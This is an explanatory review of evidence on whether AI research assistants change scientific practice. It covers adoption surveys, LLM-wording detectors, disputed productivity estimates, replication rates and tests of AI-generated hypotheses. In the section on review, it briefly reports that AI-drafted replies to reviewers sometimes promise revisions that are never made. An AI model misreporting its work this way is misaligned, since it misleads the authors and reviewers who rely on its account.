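# Are AI research assistants changing scientific practice? Evidence on ideas, checking and reproducibility

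## What do AI research assistants do, and what would show that science has changed?

An AI research assistant is a program that does part of a scientist's work on request, such as finding papers, suggesting hypotheses, writing analysis code or drafting text. Nearly all run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text or code in response to a request. The simplest assistants are chatbots, which answer one message at a time. Others are agents, in which an LLM works in steps, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter and acting on the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) observe in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that many researchers already use these assistants, mostly without much open discussion.

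Machines did scientific work before LLMs existed. Adam, a laboratory robot of the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and revised its hypotheses from the results. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, whose team built Adam, distinguishes such systems from LLM-based ones and reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a machine that carries out the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back. LLM-based assistants mostly do less than that, but a scientist in any field can use one by typing a sentence, which was not possible with Adam.

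Researchers can find out fairly easily whether scientists use these tools, but showing that the tools have changed science is much harder. Published research had well-documented weaknesses long before chatbots, so a wrong result in a 2026 paper is not by itself evidence of AI's influence.

### One project, step by step

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the tools available up to June 2026, splits research into eight stages, from the first idea to the posters and videos that publicise a finished paper. A 2017 study, described by a committee of US experts in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), helps illustrate these stages. The researchers wanted to explain why a species of butterfly migrates each season between Europe and North Africa. They hypothesised that the butterflies follow the plants they breed on and the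 nectar they feed on. They counted butterflies and plants in the field, then fitted statistical models to see whether the two rose and fell together. A team studying the same question today could use an AI assistant at nearly every stage.

Such a team would start by reading. An assistant takes a question in ordinary language, searches databases of papers, follows citations and returns a summary with references. This saves the team days of searching, but the summary may misstate a paper or leave out an important one.

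AI research assistants also suggest hypotheses. An LLM asked why the butterflies migrate will list several explanations, such as food plants, temperature, parasites and wind. More elaborate systems, such as Google's Co-Scientist in biomedicine, run several agents that propose, debate and rank ideas. Kong and colleagues warn that generated ideas often look weaker once somebody tries to carry them out.

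Then the team has to design the study, choosing the sites, the number of weeks and the statistical model. An assistant can draft the protocol, estimate how many sites the team needs and point out that warm weather affects both plants and butterflies. It can't count butterflies in the field. Kong and colleagues' scheme has no stage for fieldwork, probably because it fits computer science best, where an experiment is usually a program.

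Assistants' most visible work is coding and data analysis. An LLM writes a script that cleans the data, fits the model and draws the figures. If it has a code interpreter, it also runs the script, reads the error messages and corrects the code. But code can run without errors and still apply the wrong method. In a study of butterfly migration, for example, a script might treat a week in which nobody visited a site as a week with no butterflies there. This would distort the migration pattern without producing an error message.

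AI research assistants' help with writing ranges from correcting grammar to producing a whole manuscript. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024 that automates machine-learning research, generated complete papers for roughly $15 each. Kong and colleagues judged in mid-2026 that fully automated systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of the major conferences and journals.

Review is the last step before publication. Authors can ask an assistant to criticise a draft or to draft replies to reviewers, and reviewers can have one draft their reports. According to Kong and colleagues, automated reviews can be coherent but too lenient, and drafted replies sometimes promise revisions that are never made. They also stress that errors carry over from one stage to the next. If the script mishandled the empty weeks, the manuscript will describe the distorted pattern fluently, and a reviewer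 who sees only the manuscript is unlikely to notice.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of a word. To produce text, it uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. One is picked and added to the text, and the process repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that these probabilities fit its training text, and further training makes answers that people or automatic checks rate highly more likely.

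Nothing in that loop checks a finished sentence against the facts. True statements often come out anyway, because the training text contained many of them, which makes them probable. Where the training text is thin, the probable continuation may be right only in form. References are the clearest case. A surname, a year, a sensible title and a journal make a very regular pattern, and an LLM can complete it for a paper that nobody wrote, producing what is called a hallucinated citation. The prose reads equally well whether or not the paper exists, so a reader cannot tell from the style.

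Search tools reduce the problem by giving the model text from real papers to draw on, and they give the reader a reference to check. The search may still miss relevant papers, and the model may still distort the ones it summarizes.

Code execution helps in a different way. When a script computes an average, the computer does the arithmetic and the LLM no longer has to predict the digits. But the computer cannot detect when a script correctly calculates the wrong quantity. King similarly notes that a statistical analysis can be mathematically sound and answer the wrong question. Checking can go much further in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a formal proof, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant. Most of science has no comparable check, and King still lists false statements, invented references and invalid reasoning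 among the faults of agents in 2026.

### From chatbots to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had no access to the web at first, so scientists pasted text in and copied text out. Google released a "deep research" tool in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own in February 2025. These tools take a question, search the web for several minutes or longer, and return a report with citations. Coding agents, which work inside a folder of files and run the code they write, also became publicly available in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex in the spring.

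The generations overlap, because laboratories were building research agents well before ordinary scientists had coding agents. King's survey includes Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected an LLM to web search and automated chemistry equipment. Research agents now run for much longer. Kong and colleagues describe FARS, an automated system that ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers.

In late summer 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real, correct and useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that a full review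 would take months.

For judging the evidence, the main difference between a 2022 chatbot and a 2026 agent is how much each does between human checks. King grades this on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, a system performs one bounded task and a person interprets the result. At level 2, it joins several tasks together but needs repeated human approval. At level 3, it chooses and runs its own experiments within limits that people set. A finding about chatbots at the bottom of this scale is weak evidence about agents that work unattended for days.

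### How reliable was published science before?

The National Academies define computational reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results in a new study of the same question, with its own data. In the butterfly case, a second team reproduces the result if it runs the original scripts on the original counts and gets the same model estimates. It replicates the result if it counts again in other years and finds the same link between plants and migration.

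A result can have one of these properties without the other. If the original script mishandled the empty weeks, anyone who reruns it will get the same wrong estimates. A third property, robustness, is whether the result holds up under a different reasonable analysis of the same data.

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. The best-known study in the area, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), measured replicability despite its title. It repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals of 2008, using the original materials where possible. Of the 97 original results that were positive, 35 (36%) were statistically significant in the same direction when repeated. About 89 would have been if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured. The effects in the repeat studies were also about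 half as large on average as in the originals. The replication rate was 25% in social psychology and 50% in cognitive psychology.

The replication rate was higher in experimental economics. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated all 18 laboratory experiments of one common design that two leading journals had published from 2011 to 2014. Eleven of them (61%) replicated. With only 18 studies, one different result would change the rate by more than five percentage points, and the researchers thought it was too early to draw strong conclusions about differences between the fields.

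The usual figure for computational reproducibility comes from *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, a 2018 study of 204 papers in the journal *Science*. *Science* required authors to supply data and code on request, so the researchers requested them. They obtained materials for 44% of the papers and reproduced the findings of 26%. Even when they received code, they often could not run it without more information from the authors, according to The Scientist's *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*.

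Two larger studies, published in *Nature* in 2026, cover social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018, so their results also describe science before LLMs. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* retested claims from 164 papers and confirmed 49.3% of the papers, with effects typically less than half the original size. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and found that the authors had made them available for 24%. They could test 145 papers, of which 53% reproduced precisely and 72% at least approximately. The share that reproduced precisely was 75% where the authors had shared both data and code, and 11% where the testers had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

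The 26% and 53% rates are closer than they look, because the 2018 study counted every paper in its sample, while Miske and colleagues counted only those they could test. If the 2018 study had done the same, its rate would have been roughly 60%. Comparing AI-era papers with either rate requires using the same denominator.

### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys record what scientists use and what they think it does for them. They are almost the only source on uses that leave no mark on a paper, such as talking an idea over with a chatbot. But people estimate their own time badly, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which 637 scientists reported how much of the time they save with AI goes into checking its output. The answers are useful, but each respondent had to guess both the time saved and the time spent checking. Two of the three organisations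 behind the survey, Google and Google DeepMind, also build the tools in question.

Analyses of large numbers of papers don't rely on self-report. Researchers count words, references, authors or citations across a whole field before and after 2022. They can see when something shifted, but explaining why is harder. Scientists who adopted LLMs early may already have been more productive than their peers, and some trends are older than the tools. In a sample that ends in 2018, Miske and colleagues found that newer papers were more likely to come with data and code, so a rise in data sharing after 2022 could be part of that earlier trend.

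Experiments test cause directly. If chance decides which scientists or tasks get an assistant, a large enough difference in the results must come from the assistant. But such trials tend to be small and short, and they test whichever model was available at the time. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that a failure measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, while a demonstrated ability stays demonstrated as later models add to it. Negative results therefore go out of date faster than positive ones. Their own run with agents, which they call an experiment, has no comparison group, so it shows what agents can produce but not how much better or faster that is than what scientists would have done alone.

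Audits check finished work piece by piece, such as whether a cited paper exists, whether the code produces the published number, and whether the effect appears in new data. The replication projects above are audits. They are the most direct measure of reliability, but they are expensive. One political science journal pays a university to reproduce every article before publication, which takes about eight hours per article. Only eight of the first 116 articles reproduced on the first attempt.

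Replication rates also depend on how success is measured. The 2026 replication team applied 13 measures to its results and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A claim that replicability has risen or fallen since LLMs arrived therefore means little unless it compares similar journals using the same measure. Auditors also need to know which papers involved AI, or they cannot tell whether AI caused the errors they find.

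### Wording and practice

Word counts are the easiest of this evidence to collect. LLMs use certain words unusually often, and those words became more common in abstracts after 2022, so researchers can use the rise to estimate how many papers were written with an LLM's help. This is good evidence about who wrote the sentences, but it's easy to infer too much from it.

LLM wording in a paper is poor evidence of whether AI changed the research. One team studying butterflies might do all the research without AI, then ask a chatbot to smooth its English. Another might write its own paper after letting an agent pick the sites, write the model and interpret the output. A count of typical LLM words would flag only the first team. The share of papers with LLM wording could therefore be higher or lower than the share in which AI changed the research.

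A change in scientific practice would appear in the questions that teams choose, the designs and analyses they use, the number of errors that reach print, and the hours people spend on checking. Readers can find some of this in shared data and code, and audits can measure some of the rest. Easier writing may also change practice indirectly, since the same reviewers would have more manuscripts to review.

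## How many scientists use them, and do users publish more or better work?

Most researchers now say they use AI at work. The academic publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers worldwide for a 2026 report, and 84% described themselves as active users of AI tools, while 80% relied on general-purpose chatbots. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026), which cites the survey, reports that writing and coding were the most common routine uses. Fewer respondents used AI to generate hypotheses or develop new methods.

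The 84% counts AI use in almost any aspect of a researcher's work, so it probably includes people who only have a chatbot tidy their emails. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the figure, but some users may be too embarrassed to admit using AI in fields where colleagues disapprove, which would lower it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites evidence that computer scientists and others in quantitative or experimental fields are more open both to using AI and to admitting it. It's hard to say which bias is larger, so it's safest to read the 84% as "a large majority".

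In November 2024, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues put the share of postdocs using LLMs for literature reviews, coding and editing at one in three in *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay. This figure and the earlier one come from different groups and different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth exactly.

Usage logs avoid the errors people make when recalling their own habits. OpenAI looked at scientific research requests from June and July 2026. More than 35% of those to ChatGPT concerned reading and acquiring knowledge, more than 30% concerned writing and communication, and 7% concerned ideas and hypotheses. Software development made up nearly 30% of the use of Codex, its coding agent. In a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, data analysis and modelling accounted for 42% and research communication for 14%. Bianchini and Coroama,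 who quote both sets of figures, take them as a sign that LLMs have spread unevenly across research tasks. The two companies' percentages can't be compared directly, because the companies sort requests differently and scientists may prefer different products for different jobs. A share of requests is also a poor measure of influence, since one request that changes a hypothesis can matter more than fifty that fix grammar.

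### Estimating use from wording

Surveys and logs don't show which papers had an LLM's help, so researchers look for signs of it in the wording. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences that scientists wrote before ChatGPT, and in 9% of the sentences after an LLM has rewritten the same texts. If the word appears in 3% of sentences in this year's abstracts, a mixture of three quarters human wording and one quarter machine wording would explain it, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3%. The estimated machine share, usually written α, is then 25%.

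A single word could become more common without LLMs, so detectors use a large vocabulary. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022 and recorded how often each word occurred in the sentences of each version. From those frequencies they could compute how probable any new sentence would be as human or machine writing. For each abstract they then estimated α, the share of machine-worded sentences, by choosing the value that made all its sentences together most probable. They counted a paper as LLM-assisted if α exceeded 0.1.

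A single sentence can decide whether a paper counts. If two sentences in an eight-sentence abstract are four times as probable under machine wording as under human wording, and the other six are half as probable, the best-fitting α is 0.25, well over the threshold. If only one sentence is four times as probable and the other seven are half as probable, the best-fitting α is zero. Over thousands of papers, some of these errors should cancel out.

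Detectors also give different results for the same paper. In a sample of arXiv papers, Kusumegi and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. Their correlation with another academic detector's scores was only 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the archive. Scores based on introductions were lower than scores based on abstracts, which suggests that authors use LLMs most heavily where the text is short and prominent. Bianchini and Coroama tried two detectors for their own study but abandoned them, partly because the detectors flagged manuscripts written before LLMs were available.

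Heavy editing hides an LLM's wording, and a detector trained on GPT-3.5 may miss wording typical of newer models. The larger gap is that detectors can't find help that doesn't affect a paper's wording. For example, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote the text of *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* with no AI beyond spelling and grammar checks, but used ChatGPT and Gemini to suggest proof strategies and Claude to check the proofs.

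### Output after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues applied their detector to 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The study excluded the core AI categories on arXiv, where the number of papers was growing very fast anyway, and followed authors who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021.

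An author became an "adopter" in the month of their first flagged paper. The comparison group was authors with no flagged paper by June 2024, each given a random pretend adoption date. The researchers compared how each adopter's monthly output changed around their adoption date with how output changed in the comparison group over the same months. This removes fixed differences between authors, such as one person always writing more than another, and trends that affect everyone.

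Adopters' output rose relative to the comparison group in all three archives, and it rose most for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

| Archive | All adopters | Asian names, Asian institutions | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

In a simpler version of the analysis, adopters posted an estimated 0.83 extra papers a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN, or roughly one more paper every 14 to 22 months. Authors in the sample had averaged 2.38, 1.65 and 1.83 papers respectively in 2022. On arXiv the estimate was positive in 138 of 148 fields, including all 86 with at least 200 authors.

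Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the differences between groups to the difficulty of writing in a second language. Someone who needs a week to put a paper into good English saves more time with a chatbot than someone who needs a day. That is plausible, but they had to guess each author's language from their name and institution. Their figures for Asian-named authors at Asian institutions on arXiv also conflict. The main text gives 43.0%, but the supplement gives 37.7% and lists 43.0% as the figure for all East Asian names. If the lower number is right, working in Asia added nothing to the gain on arXiv, and the evidence for the language explanation comes mostly from the other two archives.

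The data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and deep research tools, so these are effects of chatbots that mostly helped with prose.

### Does adoption cause the extra papers?

Kusumegi and colleagues say that their design doesn't establish causation. Scientists decide when to start using an LLM, and someone with data ready for three papers in spring 2023, whose output is about to rise anyway, has more reason to start than someone just beginning fieldwork. Comparing authors with their own past doesn't remove this problem, because the bias comes from when they start.

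The detector also misclassifies some scientists. A scientist who uses an LLM only for code counts as a non-adopter, which would shrink the measured gap if help with code also speeds up work. Every co-author of a flagged paper counts as an adopter, even if only one of them used a chatbot. The results were much the same when only first and last authors, who usually do most of the writing, counted as adopters.

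Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more specific fault in how the original study dates adoption. Suppose the detector flags 15% of papers at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 15% chance of "adopting" that month, and an author who posts four has a 48% chance, so adoption tends to fall in months when authors post more papers. Because adoption is dated to the first flagged paper, the month before it can't contain one, and authors tend to post fewer papers that month. The original analysis used that month as its baseline, which makes ordinary months look productive. In the simplest version of their calculation, the apparent gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1, where p is the share of papers flagged. With 15% flagged, an author whose habits never change seems to become 18% more productive.

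They tested this in a simulation of 100,000 authors whose output had no trend and no response to LLMs. Dating adoption by first detection produced a statistically significant but false gain in 99.8% of tests, against 4.9% when they assigned the dates at random. They then rebuilt the analysis from arXiv data and compared their version of the real detector with deliberately useless ones. The real detector gave an average rise of about 43%, compared with about 45% from flagging any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find", and about 35% from flagging papers at random. Running the real detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, still gave a rise of about 12%.

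Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the artefact is real but too small to explain the whole association. Its size depends on the share of papers flagged. The random detectors had flagged 10%, 20% or 30% of papers, while the real one flagged 14.7%. Compared with a random detector set to the same rate, the real one still showed about 13% more output (95% interval 7% to 18%).

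They also tried four designs that avoid the lean-month problem. In one, they identified adopters from 2023 papers and compared those adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed roughly no change. But this design has no comparison group, so a general rise in preprint posting could account for some of the increase. Another design gave an increase of about 7%, but it put future adopters in the comparison group, which biases the result towards zero if LLMs help.

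The association is still positive, but all of these estimates are well below the original 36%. A range of 7% to 25% seems fairer for 2023 and the first half of 2024. Even that range shows only an association, since none of the new designs accounts for authors who adopted the tools because they already had papers nearly ready.

The gains by language background need even more caution, because the artefact grows with the share of papers flagged. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, warn that detectors may be less accurate on non-native English. If authors in Asia had more papers flagged, whether through heavier use or more false alarms, the original method would exaggerate their gains more than other people's. None of the designs in the reply splits authors by background, so there is no corrected version of the 89.3% figure.

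### Polished writing and weak papers

The quality of users' work is harder to study, because nobody has a direct measure of it for a million papers. As a stand-in, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They related this to the complexity of each abstract, which they measured with the Flesch score, a readability formula based on sentence and word length.

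Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, while LLM-assisted papers with more complex abstracts were less likely to be published. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024. It also held when the measure was promotional words instead of complex ones. Vocabulary accounted for most of the effect, and sentence length mattered much less.

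This finding doesn't show that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average, or that using an LLM made any paper worse. Authors may have pasted in the most ornate LLM-assisted abstracts without editing them, and authors who skip that step may skip others. Some 2024 preprints were also still in review when the data ended, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for field and month of posting.

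Editors and reviewers have long treated clear, sophisticated prose as a rough sign of care. If reviewers can no longer rely on it, they have to read the methods more closely or fall back on the author's reputation. Mathijs de Vaan, who co-led the study, called the problem for evaluators "really important and challenging" in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). Kusumegi and colleagues worry that relying on reputation would hurt the same newcomers whom LLMs help with their English.

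### What users read and cite

The evidence on reading comes from a natural experiment. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chat assistant running on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare people arriving from Bing with people arriving from Google, before and after the launch.

After Bing's chat launched, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate. The papers they opened were about two months newer on average and had fewer citations. Visits from Bing include ordinary searches as well as chat-guided ones, so the effect of the chat itself was probably larger. Adopters were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited.

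These results are more solid than the output figures, because the lean-month artefact inflates paper counts and has no obvious effect on the age of the references. Renault and colleagues did not dispute them either. But the effects are small, and they describe what individuals open or cite. A field can narrow even while its members read more widely, and an analysis of 41 million papers, covered by Physics World, suggests this has happened with AI-assisted research.

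### A randomised trial of AI feedback

To avoid self-selection, Wang and colleagues had an LLM system write comments on preprints posted to arXiv between January and June 2024, then sent the comments to authors for a randomly chosen half of the papers. Each email had a private link to a page with criticism of the manuscript, alternative titles and a grammar check. The researchers did not contact the other authors. They dropped about a tenth of the papers because these had already changed by the time the emails went out, in June and August 2024, which left 31,020 papers in 150 fields.

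Within a month, the treated papers averaged 0.044 revised versions each, and the others 0.039. The researchers lead with the relative increase of 12.55%, which amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 80 across the treated group. When they compared old and new versions, they found that the two groups differed little in surface edits such as grammar. Substantive changes, for instance on novelty or ethics, were more common among treated papers, but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

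The email also slightly increased later LLM use in writing. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of it, the estimated share of machine-written text in their abstracts over the next year was 0.150 for those who got feedback and 0.142 for those who didn't.

Revisions rose by about a fifth among authors outside English-speaking countries, early-career authors and authors with few citations. The estimates for more advantaged authors were too small to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI feedback can narrow the gap between these groups. But the comparisons in the paper's main text show only that the effect was significant in one group and not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them.

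Authors in the control group got no email, so part of the effect could come from reminding people that their paper existed. The trial also doesn't show whether the revised papers were better.

Current models are far stronger than those of early 2024, so the same email would probably contain better criticism today. But most authors can now get that criticism from a chatbot before they post, so a control group that received no email would still include people who had used AI feedback. The effect of one more unrequested review could well be smaller now, even if the review is better. The trial does show that a few authors will act on machine-written criticism they never asked for.

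*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to provide much stronger experimental evidence and was widely cited, but MIT disowned it in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The paper described a company that gave an AI tool for designing materials to about a thousand of its scientists, in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, with the largest gains going to the best scientists.

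The tool in that paper wasn't a chatbot, so the paper could never have settled what effects LLMs have. Losing it still matters because it was presented as a study that used random assignment and counted discoveries. The remaining large-scale evidence on output consists of observational counts of preprints and a trial that counted revisions. The claim that AI mostly helps the strongest scientists has also lost its best-known support. Reviews should no longer quote the 44% figure.

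### Who does what in a team

LLMs could change how scientists work together even if the number of papers stayed the same. Bianchini and Coroama looked for such changes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using 117,211 papers from PLOS ONE, a multidisciplinary journal. It requires authors to report who did what under 14 standard headings, such as software, formal analysis and drafting, which the researchers grouped into six areas.

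The researchers expected an LLM to provide some of the skill that colleagues used to provide, so that each task would need fewer people. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team that took part in writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share that helped develop the idea and methods fell by 2.6 points. For a team of ten, the drop in idea and methods work means about one fewer credited contributor in every four papers. Participation in data and coding had been growing before 2022, then dipped, and by 2025 was back at about its 2022 level. Each author also took on slightly fewer areas of work, and co-authors' roles overlapped a little less.

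Almost all of the change came from new teams, meaning authors who had never published together in exactly that combination. These teams wrote about 90% of the papers. Teams that had published together before hardly changed. Bianchini and Coroama attribute this to habit, since an established group already has a settled way of dividing the work.

The study doesn't observe who used an LLM, and because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, there is no group without it to compare against. The raw averages are another reason for doubt, since an author contributed to an average of 3.22 of the six areas in 2018 and 2019 and 3.21 in 2024 and 2025. The share of a team credited with writing was slightly higher in the later period. The estimated declines are measured from 2022, after several years, including the pandemic, in which people had been sharing tasks more. A return to pre-pandemic habits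 seems like a reasonable alternative explanation, though Bianchini and Coroama know of no other development that would fit the timing and the pattern so well.

The two researchers also published a table of their own division of labour, rating how much AI contributed under each of the 14 headings. The ratings were highest for software, data curation and visualisation, and moderate for writing. If journals asked everyone for such a table, researchers could study AI help that doesn't show up in a paper's wording.

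### Why faster work may be less thorough

Duede and colleagues used AI-assisted proofs to ask what would happen if LLMs worked as well as their keenest supporters hope. Their model assumes that the tools save time, cost almost nothing and add no errors. It also assumes that researchers lack only time, and that journals and employers reward the same things as before.

Each project begins with a discovery phase of fixed length, *s*, in which the researcher tries out an idea. They then learn what the project is worth and either drop it or develop it. Development starts with required work, *a*, which is the figures, formatting and submission that every paper needs. Optional work, *b*, comes next, such as follow-up experiments or a sensitivity analysis to test whether the result holds under other assumptions. Each extra week of optional work adds less than the one before. The researcher chooses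 which projects to develop, and for how long, to maximize long-run value per unit of time. The maximum rate is called λ.

The main result follows from how a researcher decides when to stop working on a paper. The best time to stop is when another week on the paper would add only as much as a week is worth elsewhere, which is λ. If an LLM shortens *s* or *a*, each project takes less time, so λ rises. Another week of polishing adds as much as it did before, but a week on the next project is now worth more, so the researcher stops earlier and every paper they develop is less thorough.

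An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose all projects are equally valuable, and *b* months of optional work bring a paper to *b*/(1 + *b*) of its potential. If discovery and required work take nine months together, the best choice is to spend three more on optional work. The researcher then finishes one paper a year, at 75% of its potential. If an LLM cuts the nine months to four, the best choice is two months of optional work, and the researcher finishes two papers a year, each at 67%.

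Duede and colleagues summarise this as doing "more, less well". In the example, the researcher still contributes more in total, since two papers at 67% are worth more than one at 75%, but each paper is worse. The model leaves out the extra work for everyone else of reading and checking twice as many papers.

Researchers become choosier about which projects to publish when LLMs speed up discovery, because they can quickly try another idea. They become less choosy if LLMs mainly speed up the work required for publication, since even a mediocre result then takes little effort to write up. Duede and colleagues expect the first effect in some technical fields and the second in fields built on fieldwork, where LLMs mostly help researchers analyze and write up data faster once it has been collected.

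The result on thoroughness reverses if LLMs speed up the optional work. If that work becomes four times as fast in the example and the nine months stay the same, each paper reaches 86% of its potential. When an LLM speeds up everything, papers in the example become more thorough if the optional work speeds up by a bigger factor than the rest. Journals could also encourage thoroughness. In the model, adding to the required work, for instance by insisting on documented code, leads to fewer and more thorough papers.

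The model contains no data, so it can't show which case applies to science. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 mostly helped with writing. Some of that is required work, and in the model, saving time on required work makes papers less thorough. An agent that can rerun an analysis under a dozen assumptions in an afternoon speeds up optional work. The preprints Kusumegi and colleagues studied stop in June 2024, before scientists had such agents.

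## Are the hypotheses that AI suggests worth pursuing?

In 2024, three researchers at Stanford University compared research ideas written by people with ideas written by an LLM agent. The human ideas came from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and the agent wrote about the same seven topics. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the agent's ideas as significantly more novel and, on average, as more exciting and more likely to work.

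The reviewers were reading plans for work that nobody had done yet. The same researchers therefore arranged for people to do some of it.

### Carrying the ideas out

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the 2024 study. Participants named the topics they could work on and were randomly assigned either a human idea or one from the agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours before handing in their code and a four-page paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects. Neither the participants nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a human or the agent.

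| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but lower on all of them by the end. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 points for the human ideas.

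The AI ideas lost the lead they had as proposals, but Si and colleagues' study is too small to show that they ended up worse than the human ideas. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the finished human projects were significantly better on everything except novelty. However, reviews of the same project aren't independent. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each project, none of the differences between finished projects was significant, though the AI ideas' scores had still fallen significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures.

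Part of the fall came from plans that were too ambitious. Six AI ideas called for recruiting people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, and the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. But leaving out those six projects didn't alter the conclusions.

In their comments, reviewers of proposals tended to assume that the method would work, and several wrote that they would be excited if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. One reviewer marked down an AI idea because it "does not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach". Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of proposals rarely mentioned.

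Participants working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those working on human ideas. This may have put the AI ideas at a disadvantage, although reviewers rated the code equally good. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting LLMs, because those were cheap to test. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and a current model might write ideas that hold up better when tested.

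The finding about reviewers should hold for longer, because it concerns people. On most measures, an idea's score before the work was done correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that reviewers found most exciting at first tended to score lower on excitement afterwards.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar weakness in a smaller test. They compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out against untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge shown only the final text of each preferred the untested rewrite in ten of the 26 pairs, and letting the judge look up related work didn't prevent this.

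### Asking the authors of 121,640 papers

Computer scientists' ideas about prompting are a small part of research. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists in other fields to judge AI hypotheses close to their own recent work. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, about two thirds of them in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry. An LLM extracted each paper's hypotheses, the puzzle it addressed and the background facts. The researchers then gave 26 LLMs only the puzzle and the background, and each LLM proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had.

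Authors rated five of the hypotheses generated for their own paper, scoring each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true, and their willingness to pursue it. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, but only 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, but the researchers couldn't check whether respondents had stronger feelings about AI.

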